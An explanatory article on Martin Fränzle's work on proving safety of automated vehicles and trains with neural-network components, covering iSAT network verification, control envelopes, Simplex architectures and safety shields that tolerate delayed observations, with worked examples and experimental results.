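# Martin Fränzle on Provable Safety and Shielding for Cyber-Physical Systems with Learned Components

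## The problem Fränzle addresses and the parts of his answer

Martin Fränzle is a computer scientist at the University of Oldenburg in Germany who works on mathematical methods for showing that cyber-physical systems are safe. In these systems, software controls physical processes, as in an automated car, a train or a power network. Many now contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from a programmer's instructions. The methods engineers have so far used to argue that a system is safe are poorly suited to such components. Fränzle and various co-authors have worked on this problem since at least 2018, mostly for automated driving.

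He studied computer science, mathematics and logic in Kiel while training and working in the emergency medical services, and received his doctorate there in 1997. He then held posts in Oldenburg and at the Technical University of Denmark, and became a professor in Oldenburg in 2004. The University of Oldenburg's *Prof. Dr. Martin Fränzle*, a curriculum vitae dated June 2026, lists him as head of the group Foundations and Applications of Systems of Cyber-Physical Systems since April 2022. Before that, he led the university's hybrid systems group.

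Fränzle has worked on hybrid systems for most of his career. These are mathematical models that combine continuous change, such as the speed of a car, with discrete jumps, such as software switching from cruising to braking. Questions about these models quickly lead to large logical combinations of nonlinear equations and inequalities. Fränzle co-developed iSAT, a solver for such problems, which he and his co-authors later applied to neural networks. He has also worked on correctness certificates that stay valid despite manufacturing tolerances or incomplete information. From that point of view, the occasional errors of a perception network are another disturbance to allow for.

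Nearly all of this is joint work. Fränzle has published with more than 200 researchers, according to Rauh, Finkbeiner and Kröger (2026) in *Design and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, the volume of essays for his sixtieth birthday.

### A car at a pedestrian crossing

*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) divides an automated driving system into components for perceiving the surroundings and the vehicle's own state, planning what the vehicle will do, and controlling the vehicle to carry out the plan. In an automated car approaching a pedestrian crossing, for instance, a camera might deliver ten images a second, and a neural network would mark the pedestrians in each. A planner would then decide whether to slow down, and a controller would turn the decision into brake pressure. The network is the learned component.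 Engineers train it by adjusting its parameters until its output matches the labels on a large collection of example images, rather than by writing a rule for what a pedestrian looks like.

The car's software and the street form a closed loop, in which each acts on the other over time. Braking changes where the car is a moment later, which changes the next image and therefore the next decision. The same error can be harmless or dangerous depending on when it occurs. Suppose the car travels at 14 metres per second, about 50 km/h, and can brake at 7 metres per second squared. It then needs 14 metres to stop, and it covers 1.4 metres between one image and the next. If a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead, the network can miss her in eighteen images in a row and the car will still stop in time. At 15 metres, the car will be unable to stop before reaching her if the network misses her in even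 one image.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof, usually by computer, that every behaviour of a model satisfies a stated property. Here the property might be that the car never enters the crossing while a pedestrian is on it. The model would contain the equations of the car's motion, an assumption about how fast people walk, and the software. The proof covers all the infinitely many speeds and distances the model allows, whereas a test drive covers only those that occurred. The proof applies to the street only as far as the model's assumptions hold there.

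Verifying the planner and the brake controller is demanding but familiar work. The network is harder to verify, only partly because of its size. Ideally, a proof would show that the network reports a pedestrian whenever the image contains one. But no formula defines the set of images that contain a pedestrian, which is why engineers have to train a network. It is therefore not obvious which property to prove.

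### What to verify

Fränzle gave a talk titled *What to verify if your driving functions depend on machine learning* for SafeTRANS, a German competence cluster for the safety of transport systems. In it, he proposes combining existing statistical guarantees on how well learned components generalise from individual data points with knowledge about the rest of the system and the world. *Perspectives on the Validation and Verification of Machine Learning Systems* (Damm, Fränzle, Gerwinn and Kröger, 2018) deals with the same subject for highly automated vehicles.

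Knowledge about the system is knowledge of its functional architecture, including which component feeds which and where an independent sensor or a check could catch an error before it reaches the brakes. Knowledge about the world comes partly from physics. A pedestrian cannot move twenty metres between two images, so if the network reports her at positions that far apart, at least one report is wrong. Physics also allows people to generalise from a single observation. SafeTRANS's *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023), to which Fränzle contributed, points out that a person who has once found a situation uncontrollable knows at once that it would also be uncontrollable at a higher speed or with a heavier vehicle. The person draws a conclusion about uncountably many cases from one example, and according to the roadmap, it is poorly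 understood how a learning algorithm could do the same.

Fränzle calls the other part of the knowledge about the world its ontology, meaning the kinds of object that exist and the relations between them. For example, cars and trucks are both vehicles, and vehicles stand on the road surface. How finely the ontology divides things can affect safety. The SafeTRANS contributors describe a database that labels people only as pedestrians, without separating adults from children. A driver assistance system built on it might rely on everyone looking before stepping into the road, but a child may run after a ball without looking.

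Fränzle argues that these ingredients make it possible to formulate and solve a verification problem for the whole architecture, including its learned components. Traditional safety mechanisms then link the performance of the perception system to the safety of the driving function. The goal is to verify the driving function, and a property of the network is worth proving to the extent that it helps with that.

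The proposal differs from much research on neural networks, which usually aims to show that a network's decision stays the same when its input changes slightly. SafeTRANS objects that, in current work, the permitted changes have little to do with the requirements of particular applications and mostly ignore how much the safety impact varies between misclassifications. It also objects that the resulting guarantees are not connected to the mechanisms that protect the system at runtime. The contributors suspect that robustness against every small change may be too strong a demand, since it typically reduces prediction performance, and they would rather concentrate on inputs that are likely to occur and could do harm. The criticism doesn't rule out proofs about networks, some of which are Fränzle's own, but it raises the question of what each proof contributes to the vehicle's safety.

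### Why a guarantee for the network is not a proof for the car

A statistical guarantee for a learned component has roughly this form: with confidence 1 − δ, the component errs on at most a share ε of its inputs, provided that they come from the same source as the test inputs. If a network makes no mistakes on n independent test images, the guarantee holds once (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ. For δ = 0.05, n must be about 3/ε. About 3,000 test images without a mistake therefore support an error rate of at most one in a thousand, and 3 million support one in a million. At one error in a thousand, the network in the example would still make about 36 errors in an hour of driving.

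Whether any of the 36 errors endangers anybody depends partly on what the system misidentifies and, as the crossing example showed, how far away it is. The error rate measures neither. Someone may be hurt if the system takes a pedestrian for a waste bin, whereas confusing the bin with a post box is harmless. Errors also tend to occur in succession. If low sun hides a pedestrian in one image, it will probably hide her in the next, so raising one in a thousand to the eighteenth power does not give the chance of eighteen misses in a row.

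The proviso about the source of the inputs causes a further difficulty, because a car on the road meets scenes unlike those in its test data, and neural networks tend to be overconfident on such inputs. The closed loop makes this worse, because the car's decisions affect what its camera records. A car that brakes late will see more pedestrians at close range than the careful drivers who collected the data did. Engineers can respond by limiting automated driving to certain conditions, called the operational design domain. SafeTRANS gives the example of a function approved only for motorway stretches without construction work. At the level of automation in the example, however, the car itself has to notice the roadworks early enough to hand over to the driver, so the restriction also relies on perception.

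In *Safer Than Perception*, Fränzle and Hein (2024) expect that society will accept only an accident rate orders of magnitude below the error rate of any perception system with learned parts. They add that reaching an extremely low error rate and providing evidence of having reached it are separate problems, both very hard. They argue that a vehicle can be more reliable than its perception, because many perception errors never change a decision. If it could not, there would be little hope of showing that it is safe enough.

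Other researchers also treat the step from a correct component to a safe vehicle as a separate task. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) introduces a runtime monitor for a perception component and presents an assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence, that links the component's correct operation to the system's safety.

### Shields, guards and the Simplex architecture

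In Fränzle's work, a shield is a runtime component, computed from a model and a safety specification, that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. If the planner at the crossing commands acceleration and, according to the model, this could end in a collision, the shield issues a brake command instead. A guard condition is a logical condition on percepts that must hold before a safety-critical manoeuvre may start. A percept is a single output of the perception system, such as "pedestrian in this cell". The fallback is the safer behaviour that the system adopts when it cannot show that the preferred action is safe, such as waiting behind a parked lorry instead of overtaking it. Fränzle and Hein require the car to fall back also when the evaluation of the guard is inconclusive.

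The Simplex architecture, an older design in control engineering, rests on a similar idea. Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan described it in 1998 as a way to upgrade control software safely while a system is running. It combines a complex controller, which performs well but is unverified, with a simple backup controller. Today the complex controller might be a neural network. The backup may perform less well, but engineers have proved that it keeps the system out of danger from every state in some set R. A decision module keeps the complex controller running as long as the system cannot leave R before the next check. Otherwise it switches to the backup while the system is still in R, so the backup can keep it safe.

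At the crossing, the simple controller could be full braking. R would then contain every combination of speed v and distance d to the crossing for which v²/(2b) ≤ d, where b is the deceleration under full braking. With the earlier figures, the boundary lies at 14 metres. This design is attractive because the complex controller needs no proof. Only the braking, the set R and the switch need one, and they are far simpler. A cautious choice of R reduces performance, however, because it makes the car brake when it doesn't need to.

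The weak point for an automated car is the information that reaches the switch. The car can measure its own speed well, but it can detect a person on the crossing only through its perception system. An architecture that protects against the errors of a learned controller therefore still depends on a learned component for one of its inputs, and if the network misses the pedestrian, the switch is not triggered. A shield has the same weakness. Guard conditions are also relevant here, since Fränzle and Hein see uses for them inside shields and Simplex-type architectures, as well as in front of single manoeuvres.

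### From sensor to action

Fränzle's three mechanisms act at different points in the chain. Engineers use iSAT to prove properties of the network itself before the car is on the road. In *Functional Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems Containing Machine-Learnt Components* (2021), Moradkhani and Fränzle apply the solver to networks with curved internal functions, which most comparable tools do not support.

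Guard conditions apply while the car is driving, at the point where perception results enter a decision. Fränzle, Hagemann and colleagues (2023) bound how often a guard gives a wrong result, in an earlier paper also called *Safer Than Perception*. Fränzle and Hein rewrite the guard so that errors in single percepts lead to a wrong decision less often.

The shield is the last step between the planner and the brakes, so it can correct an unsafe command as long as its own information about the street is right. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023), Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues compute shields that remain safe when observations of the street arrive late. The team is from Graz University of Technology, with Fränzle as the Oldenburg member. Their guarantee does not cover wrong observations.

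The three mechanisms come from separate papers by different teams, listed under *Martin Fränzle* in the computer science bibliography dblp, and nobody has combined them in a single vehicle. The talk gives a reason to consider them together, but each result has its own model and assumptions.

The latest work on the subject by Fränzle alone in the list is *AI Components for High Integrity, Safety-Critical Human-Cyber-Physical Systems*, a tutorial for a 2024 school on trustworthy software in Chongqing. The volume of lectures has a 2025 copyright date in Springer's catalogue, *Book titles in this series*. In the tutorial's subtitle, he calls such components a challenge for formal methods, his own field, which uses mathematical specification and proof. Several of his joint papers from 2025 and 2026 are about how to monitor systems while they run. One, with Ishan Saxena and Bernd Westphal, is about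 the spatial properties of automated driving functions, and another, with Bernd Finkbeiner, Florian Kohn and Paul Kröger, is about monitors that have to work under uncertainty.

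## Proving properties of a neural network with the iSAT solver

A trained neural network is a fixed formula. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and applies an activation function, often an S-shaped curve, to the sum. Fränzle and his co-authors use iSAT to prove statements about this formula for every input in a given range. iSAT is an SMT solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a logical combination of arithmetic constraints or proves that none exist.

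### From a trained network to constraints

Write the network as o = F(i), where i stands for the inputs, o for the outputs and F for the formula. The property to prove links a condition Φ on the inputs to a condition Ψ on the outputs: whenever Φ(i) holds, Ψ(o) must hold too. The solver receives the network, the input condition and the opposite of the output condition:

o = F(i) and Φ(i) and not Ψ(o)

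A solution to this system is a counterexample, an input within the permitted range for which the network gives a forbidden output. If the solver finds that the system has no solution (is unsatisfiable), the property holds for every input that meets Φ.

*Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT* (Grundt, Jurj and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to networks that advise a train when to make an emergency stop. The team, which includes Fränzle, comes from Oldenburg and the German Aerospace Center. Each network receives the train's speed, the position of its front and the position of the rear of the train ahead, and returns one score for braking and one against. Φ might state that the train runs at 20 to 80 metres per second with at most 400 metres to the train ahead, and Ψ that the score for braking is at least as large as the score against. iSAT then searches the whole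 range allowed by Φ for a case in which the score against is larger.

### Narrowing and splitting intervals

Fränzle published the iSAT algorithm in 2007 with Christian Herde, Stefan Ratschan, Tobias Schubert and Tino Teige. The algorithm keeps an interval for each variable and removes the parts that cannot contain a solution. Take a single neuron with the output y = sig(2x − 1), where sig(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid, a curve that rises from 0 to 1. If x lies between 0 and 1, then 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1. Because the sigmoid is increasing, the solver only needs its values at the two ends, which put y between about 0.27 and 0.73. No value in this interval satisfies the constraint y > 0.8, so the neuron cannot output more than 0.8 for any x between 0 and 1.

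Narrowing also works backwards. If y has to be at least 0.6, then by the inverse of the sigmoid, 2x − 1 must be at least 0.405, so x must be at least about 0.70. The solver has discarded 70 percent of the input range without trying any value in it. In a network, the shorter interval for x then tightens the intervals of every neuron that depends on x. The narrowing continues until the intervals stop changing or one becomes empty, which is a contradiction. iSAT rounds the ends of its intervals outwards, so the computer's limited precision never excludes a true solution.

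Intervals do not record how variables depend on each other. Suppose a second neuron computes sig(1 − 2x) and the network adds the two outputs. The sum is exactly 1 for every x, but an interval calculation treats the outputs as independent and puts the sum anywhere between 0.54 and 1.46. Splitting the interval for x in half and examining each half separately narrows the range to between 0.77 and 1.23, and using quarters narrows it to between 0.88 and 1.12. When one part leads to a contradiction, iSAT goes back and examines another. If every part leads to a contradiction, the system is unsatisfiable. Splitting can take a lot of computation, because cutting three inputs into four parts each gives 64 boxes, and cutting ten inputs the same way gives more than a million.

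The search may also end without an answer. Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues explain in *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* that the solver ignores narrowing steps that shrink an interval too little, because they could go on forever, and stops splitting intervals below a minimum width. It may then return a candidate solution, a small box in which each constraint can be satisfied, though perhaps not all at the same point. For example, no pair of numbers satisfies both y = x and y = x + 0.0001. But if x and y each range from 0.50 to 0.51, each equation has many solutions in that box, and a narrowing step removes only a hundredth of an interval. With coarse settings, the solver would return the box. An engineer can then run the network on a point inside a candidate box. If the output violates the property, the point is a real counterexample. Otherwise, the property remains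 neither proved nor refuted.

### Sixteen networks for braking a train

The train example is a simplified function from the European Train Control System. It assumes that the train ahead is standing still, the train behind can brake at 0.7 metres per second squared, and 400 metres must remain between them. At 40 metres per second, the train needs about 1,143 metres to stop, so the network should advise braking once the gap falls below about 1,543 metres. This calculation doesn't require a neural network, but it is a convenient test because a formula gives the right answer for every input, which is not the case for recognising pedestrians in a camera image. Grundt and colleagues used the formula to generate 200,000 training examples and trained 16 networks on them, with two to five hidden layers (the layers between input and output) and 24 to 500 hidden neurons.

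They then compared three ways of expressing the sigmoid in iSAT. The compositional encoding builds it from operations iSAT already supports. Since these don't include division, z = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) becomes z · (1 + e⁻ˣ) = 1, and the solver narrows the intervals for each operation in turn. For the dedicated encoding, they added the sigmoid and its inverse to the solver, so that it handles the whole function in one step. The approximating encoding replaces the curve with a staircase of boxes. For example, for sums between 0 and 0.5, it only restricts the output to between 0.5 and 0.62. Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella had used such boxes in 2010 with HySAT, the predecessor of iSAT. The boxes contain the true curve, so a proof based on them is valid, but an apparent counterexample may result only from the approximation.

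For the first comparison, the team combined each network with four input conditions, which gave 64 runs per encoding, and limited each run to four hours. It then dropped the approximating encoding and tried the other two on harder tasks.

| Encoding of the sigmoid | Runs finished in the first comparison (of 64) | Networks proved on the harder braking property (of 16) | Queries proved on handwritten digits (of 360) |
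|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated | 36 | 6 | 119 |
| Compositional | 32 | 2 | 118 |
| Approximating | 26 | not tried | not tried |

A run can finish with a proof, but also with a solution or a candidate solution. Under one of the four conditions, the train always has to brake. For that condition, the dedicated and compositional encodings each led to proofs for two networks, and the approximating encoding led to none. The approximating encoding was also slower in many runs, often by a factor of ten or more. Grundt and colleagues suspect that the number of cases is the cause. The staircase has 34 steps, so a network with 500 hidden neurons adds 17,000 cases to the formula.

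The harder property, described earlier, is that the network must always advise braking at speeds between 20 and 80 metres per second if the gap is at most 400 metres. With the dedicated encoding, the solver found proofs for networks with up to 200 hidden neurons. Size alone did not decide the outcome, since the solver succeeded with four layers of 50 neurons but failed with four layers of 12.

These six proofs cover a region outside the training data, because every training example had a gap of at least 400 metres. Neither a test on new examples from the same source nor a statistical guarantee based on such a test would have covered that region.

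### Handwritten digits

The digit networks are larger, with 588 and 1,176 hidden neurons, and take images of 28 by 28 pixels as input. For 20 sample images, Grundt and colleagues let every pixel vary by up to one percent of the brightness range and checked whether any such change could make the network rank a wrong digit above the correct one. Each of the nine wrong digits required a separate query, for a total of 180 queries per network. The paper reports 119 networks proved safe, but this figure counts queries, as there were only two networks. An image is proved safe from misclassification only if all nine of its queries are proved, so the 119 proofs can cover at most 13 of the 40 combinations of image and network. All the other runs reached the time limit, and the dedicated encoding had almost no advantage.

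Long sums are part of the difficulty. The team noticed that iSAT's preparation time grew exponentially with the number of terms in a sum, because the solver stored long sums as unbalanced trees. Balanced trees made preparation and solving faster, but sums of more than 4,096 terms still exhausted 16 gigabytes of memory. A fully connected neuron reading a one-megapixel grey image would have to add a million terms. The experiments are therefore a long way from the networks that find pedestrians in camera images, even apart from the problem of stating what such a network should do.

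Grundt and colleagues think iSAT's strength lies more in the variety of activation functions it can handle than in its treatment of the linear parts. They recommend a dedicated encoding only for functions that occur often enough to justify the programming work.

### Other activation functions and networks with memory

Many tools for verifying neural networks require activation functions made of straight pieces. The most common such function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Reluplex, a solver that Guy Katz and his colleagues at Stanford published in 2017, is one of these tools. They used it to prove and disprove properties of 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 hidden neurons. A sigmoid has no straight pieces, so these tools can only approximate it.

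Moradkhani and Fränzle chose iSAT for this reason. They study multilayer perceptrons, which pass values only forwards from layer to layer. The network in the train example is of this type. They name size, nonlinearity and non-convexity as the obstacles for existing solvers. Non-convexity means a point between two solutions need not be a solution, so a solver cannot draw conclusions about a region from its corners.

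Moradkhani, Fibich and Fränzle (2023), in *Verification of LSTM Neural Networks with Non-linear Activation Functions*, extend the approach to long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs. Such a network processes a sequence, for example the successive positions of a pedestrian, and carries a memory from one step to the next. In a standard LSTM, the memory c changes according to

cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · gₜ

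Here fₜ determines how much of the old memory remains, gₜ is the new content, and iₜ determines how much of that content is added. Sigmoids compute fₜ and iₜ, and a similar curve, the hyperbolic tangent, computes gₜ. The equation also multiplies variables together, which is another kind of nonlinearity, but iSAT accepts products as well as curves. For a sequence of twenty inputs, the constraint system needs twenty copies of the equations, with the memory from each copy feeding into the next.

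### From the network to the moving train

The braking proofs cover only the network. A network that always advised braking would also satisfy the property, but no train could run with it. The property also applies only when the train is within 400 metres of the one ahead. A train travelling at 40 metres per second that first brakes at that distance needs 1,143 metres to stop and will hit the train in front. To rule out a collision, a proof has to include the train's motion and the effect of each decision on the network's next input.

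One way is to unroll the closed loop, much as with an LSTM. The constraint system then contains a copy of the network and the equations of motion for every time step, and the solver searches for a run that begins in a permitted state and ends in an unsafe one. Scheibler and colleagues, a group in Freiburg, did this with iSAT3, a later version of the solver, for a cart balancing a pole. Their controller acts every 20 milliseconds. iSAT3 does not support differential equations, so they approximated the motion within each interval by ten smaller steps. One interval produced more than 400 constraints, so one second of balancing would take over 20,000. The group reduced time and memory by building the network and the cart's motion into the solver as single operations, but could still analyse only short periods. Their proofs also apply to the approximated motion, not directly to the differential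 equations.

More recent tools mostly compute a region guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach, and pass it alternately through the controller and the physics to move it forward in time. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, compare five of these tools on 12 closed-loop problems in an annual friendly competition. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, repeat the comparison with four tools on the same problems, again without iSAT, and find essentially the same outcomes.

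In one problem, a network controls a car's distance from the car ahead, which suddenly slows down. All four tools in the 2026 round proved that the distance stays safe for the next five seconds, each in about three seconds of computing time or less. For a pole-balancing cart, the tool CORA covered ten seconds, or 500 control steps, in under four minutes, after its developers had shrunk each range of starting values to 40 percent of its original size. Most of the other tools made no progress on that problem. The computed region tends to grow with each step until it overlaps with unsafe states that the real system never reaches, and the tool then returns "unknown", an outcome comparable to iSAT's candidate solution. Training a controller on whole sets of states can help. CORA needed about two seconds for a robot controller trained this way, compared with 412 seconds for a conventionally trained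 one.

These figures suggest that the 2022 experiments with iSAT no longer represent the state of the art in speed, although the comparison is rough. Three of the 2026 tools handled a sigmoid network with 192 hidden neurons over 30 control steps in three to seven seconds, but they started from intervals only 0.01 wide. The braking property covers speeds from 20 to 80 metres per second and every gap up to 400 metres. Grundt and colleagues had called a comparison with other tools indispensable. The controllers in the competition are also small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and their guarantees cover only seconds.

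### Guarantees without a time limit

Proving safety for a journey of any length requires induction, and a query about the network alone can establish the inductive step. Suppose the network on the train decides at least every T seconds, and the train holds its speed v when it is not braking. The network must advise braking whenever the gap is smaller than 400 + vT + v²/1.4 metres, where v²/1.4 is the braking distance. If the gap is at least 400 + v²/1.4 metres at the start, this inequality continues to hold. While the train brakes, the gap and the braking distance shrink by the same amount. If the network decides against braking, the gap exceeds 400 + v²/1.4 metres by at least vT, and the train covers at most vT metres before the next decision. The train therefore never enters the 400-metre margin.

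The requirement still consists of a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs, which is the form iSAT checks, but it now leads to a statement about the moving train. It is also stricter than the property in the experiments. With T at one second, a train at 40 metres per second must brake from 1,583 metres, but in the training examples braking starts only at 1,543 metres, so even a network that had learned its examples perfectly would fail the requirement.

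Such a rule is called a control envelope. It specifies which actions are safe in each state and leaves the choice among them to the controller. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) developed a general method for transferring an envelope's safety proof to a particular network. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, applied it to a car following another on a single motorway lane. Their envelope permits an action only if the car could still stop in time afterwards, even with its weakest guaranteed braking and the car in front braking as hard as it can. They proved with the theorem prover KeYmaera X that a car that stays inside the envelope never collides with the one in front. The proof holds for trips of any length and for varying reaction times.

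Neither of the two networks they then checked stays inside it. In the first, the check found 14,917 input regions with a forbidden action. The car in front had rarely braked hard in the training simulator, so the network had not learned to allow for it. For the second network, the team added sudden emergency braking to the training and reduced the size to two layers of 16 neurons. This network completed 1,000 simulated test drives without a crash, yet the check still found 11,059 such regions. Simulations that started from these regions and had the car in front brake hard ended in 8,713 crashes. In 40 of these cases, even an emergency stop led to a crash, which Prebet and colleagues attribute to the simulator's coarse time steps.

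The study also exposed a mismatch between the model and the simulator. In the written specification, the command "brake" slows the car down. In the simulator's default setting, the command lowers a target speed by one notch, so a car travelling well below its target speed accelerates when told to brake. A proof based on the specification does not apply to such a car, and the team had to change the setting before training its networks. A similar but smaller mismatch arises between the formula F and the onboard computer, which rounds its results. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, address it with guarantees that hold for unlimited time and account for finite precision.

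The networks for the train and the motorway car both receive positions and speeds as numbers, and the proofs assume these numbers are correct. If a network fails the check, as both motorway networks did, engineers can retrain it or add a shield, which uses the envelope to replace forbidden actions while the car is driving.

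## Shields that stay safe when observations arrive late

Designing a shield requires working out which actions are safe in each situation. For a car following another in a single lane, engineers can derive this from the stopping distance. In more complicated traffic, a program can compute it by solving a safety game, in which the agent must avoid unsafe states whatever its environment does. Fränzle has worked on a harder version of this game, in which the agent sees the environment only after a delay.

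Roderick Bloem, Bettina Könighofer, Robert Könighofer and Chao Wang introduced shields in 2015 for reactive systems, which respond to a continuing stream of inputs. In 2018, Alshiekh, Bloem, Bettina Könighofer and others applied them to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards for the actions it tries. In *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022), Bettina Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues explain that such an agent needs supervision while it is running because nobody knows its behaviour in advance and so nobody can verify it beforehand.

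### From a safety game to a shield

Shield synthesis starts with a graph of states. In each round, the environment makes a move, such as a pedestrian taking a step, and the agent chooses an action, such as braking. Together they determine the next state. The safety specification marks some states as unsafe. In the pedestrian model of Cano Córdoba and colleagues, a round lasts half a second, during which the car can speed up or slow down by 1 metre per second. A state is unsafe if the car is going faster than 2 metres per second with a pedestrian less than 5 metres ahead.

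The program then works backwards from the unsafe states. Suppose the car is 6 metres from a pedestrian and travelling at 10 metres per second. This state is not yet unsafe, but if the pedestrian stands still, half a second of braking will leave the car 1.25 metres from her at 9 metres per second. The program therefore marks the state as dangerous. It also marks the state in which the car is 11 metres away at 11 metres per second, because half a second of braking leaves the car 5.75 metres away at 10 metres per second. The program continues until it finds no more dangerous states. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from November 2025, the computing time grows in proportion to the size of the graph.

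From every remaining state, at least one action leads to another remaining state, whatever the environment does. The maximally permissive strategy lists all such actions for each state. A pre-shield gives the agent this list to choose from. A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen and, if it is not on the list, replaces it with one that is.

Safety follows by induction, as with the control envelope for the motorway car, because a listed action always leads from one safe state to another. The argument holds however the agent chooses, so the agent could be a large neural network or a random number generator. Unlike in the design-time proofs with iSAT, the effort depends on the size of the traffic model, not the network.

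### What the shield knows after a delay

The argument assumes that the shield sees the present state. In real cars, observations can arrive late because the software needs time to find pedestrians in an image, and because cars that coordinate by radio can exchange only a limited number of messages. Mingshuai Chen, Fränzle, Yangjia Li, Peter Mosaad and Naijun Zhan studied safety games with such delays in *What's to Come is Still Unsure?* (2018). The extended version is *Indecision and delays are the parents of failure* (Chen, Fränzle and colleagues, 2020).

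With a delay of δ rounds, the shield has the state from δ rounds ago and the δ actions the car has committed to since then. It can calculate the car's present position and speed from these. In the pedestrian model, a person can move 1 metre per round. At a delay of 3 rounds, the shield's information is one and a half seconds old, and the pedestrian may be up to 3 metres from the last observed position. The shield may permit an action only if it is safe for every position the pedestrian could have reached.

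Chen and his co-authors use a small game to show why the shield has to remember its actions. From state 1, action *a* leads to state 2 and action *b* leads to state 3. In state 2 only *a* is safe, and in state 3 only *b* is. Without delay, the agent sees the current state and picks the safe action. With a delay of one round, it may see state 1 when the game has already moved on to 2 or 3, so it has to work out the current state from its own last action. With a delay of two rounds, the agent has no strategy that is certain to keep it safe, even with perfect memory.

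### Solving the game for longer and longer delays

The direct way to handle delay is to add the queue of committed actions to each state and solve the result as an ordinary game. With m actions and a delay of δ, this multiplies the number of states by m^δ. The car in the 2023 paper's experiments can accelerate, brake or coast, so at a delay of 3 there are 27 possible queues for every state. A robot in the same paper has 25 moves, which gives 15,625 queues at the same delay.

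Chen and colleagues increase the delay one round at a time instead of building this large game all at once. Their algorithm first solves the game without delay. To go from delay k to delay k + 1, it works out which states can follow each observed state and possible queue, given the oldest action in the queue and any move by the environment. For these next states, the information is only k rounds old, so the strategy for delay k already lists the safe actions. The algorithm keeps only the actions listed for all of them. If none remain, it also removes the earlier actions that lead to this dead end.

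Before increasing the delay again, the algorithm discards every state that has become uncontrollable, meaning one where no queue leaves the agent a safe action. It can do this because such a state will also be uncontrollable at longer delays. An agent that could stay safe with older information could also stay safe with newer information, since it could wait before using it.

In the worst case, the algorithm discards nothing and its complexity is still exponential in the delay. But in benchmarks by Chen and his co-authors, even a simple implementation was faster than leading general-purpose tools once delays became significant.

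The resulting strategy also covers delays that vary. If messages carry time stamps and arrive at most δ rounds late, the controller can hold early arrivals until they are due, so their order doesn't matter. Messages may also get lost, as long as the newest information is never more than δ rounds old. The strategy does not cover messages with wrong content.

### Choosing the replacement action

When several safe actions are available, a post-shield needs a rule for choosing between them. Cano Córdoba and colleagues propose two scores for states. The controllability of a state is the longest delay, up to a chosen maximum, at which the agent can still stay safe from there. Its robustness is the number of rounds on the shortest path to an unsafe state. Because the present state hasn't been observed yet, the shield averages the score over all the states each safe action could lead to, and picks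 the action with the highest average. The average treats all moves by the environment as equally likely. If they aren't, the shield may intervene more often than necessary, but it will still choose only safe actions.

The scores usually agree, but Cano Córdoba (2025) proves in his doctoral thesis at Graz, *Towards Responsible AI*, that they can differ by any amount. If the environment has only one possible move in every state, the agent can calculate the present state from old information, so even a state right next to danger is controllable at any delay. Conversely, a state many steps from danger can be uncontrollable if the environment can steer the game to a state where the right action depends on something the agent has not yet seen. Controllability is the more relevant score for delay, but it takes longer to compute at short delays because the program has to solve the game up to the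 chosen maximum.

### Reckless driving in CARLA

The 2023 team tested its shields in CARLA, a driving simulator. As the driver, it used CARLA's default driving program, which it had modified to drive recklessly, instead of a neural network. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, which holds for any driver, but it does affect how often the shield intervenes. The experiments also don't show how smoothly a shielded neural network would drive.

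In one scenario, two cars approach an intersection without traffic lights or signs, and the shield controls one of them. The model records each car's distance from the crossing in steps of 2 metres and its speed in steps of 1 metre per second, which gives about 1.15 million combinations. Without delay, the shielded car brakes continuously until the danger has passed. With longer delays, the shield brakes earlier and often switches on and off, because it has to allow for the worst the other car could do until observations rule that out. Cano Córdoba and colleagues varied the positions and speeds and report no collisions, but they don't say how many scenarios they tested.

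Computing the shield for the two cars took 13 seconds at a delay of one round, 48 seconds at two rounds and 167 seconds at three. The thesis also reports 1.5 seconds for no delay. After the first round, each additional round multiplied the time by about 3.5, so at the same rate a delay of six rounds, or three seconds, would take around two hours. The shield is computed before the car drives, so these times are tolerable for a fixed scenario. Shields for the pedestrian scenario took 9, 34 and 119 seconds at the same delays.

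The absence of collisions is encouraging, but the formal guarantee relies on definitions of unsafe states that differ slightly from real collisions. In the two-car model, a collision is a state in which both cars are equally far from the crossing. The shield must therefore prevent the harmless case in which both are 50 metres away, but it may allow one car to be at the crossing point while the other is 2 metres short of it. In the pedestrian model, a car moving at 2 metres per second or less is never in an unsafe state, even if it touches someone. These definitions keep the games small, but a shield for a real car would need a more exact definition of what it must prevent.

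### What caution costs

A second experiment measures how much delay reduces performance. A robot collects treasures in a grid with dead ends while a child chases it, partly at random, and the shield must keep them from colliding. The table gives the number of treasures collected and shield interventions in 2,000 rounds, averaged over 100 games. The figures for the pre-shield come from the thesis.

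| Type of shield | Result | No delay | Delay 1 | Delay 2 | Delay 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Treasures | 42.5 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 26.8 |
| Robustness | Interventions | 90.9 | 107.5 | 114.1 | 122.0 |
| Controllability | Treasures | 41.3 | 33.9 | 31.8 | 27.5 |
| Controllability | Interventions | 85.0 | 95.9 | 106.9 | 122.7 |
| Pre-shield | Treasures | 50.1 | 36.0 | 34.6 | 30.2 |
| Pre-shield | Interventions | 117.4 | 150.4 | 160.1 | 182.2 |

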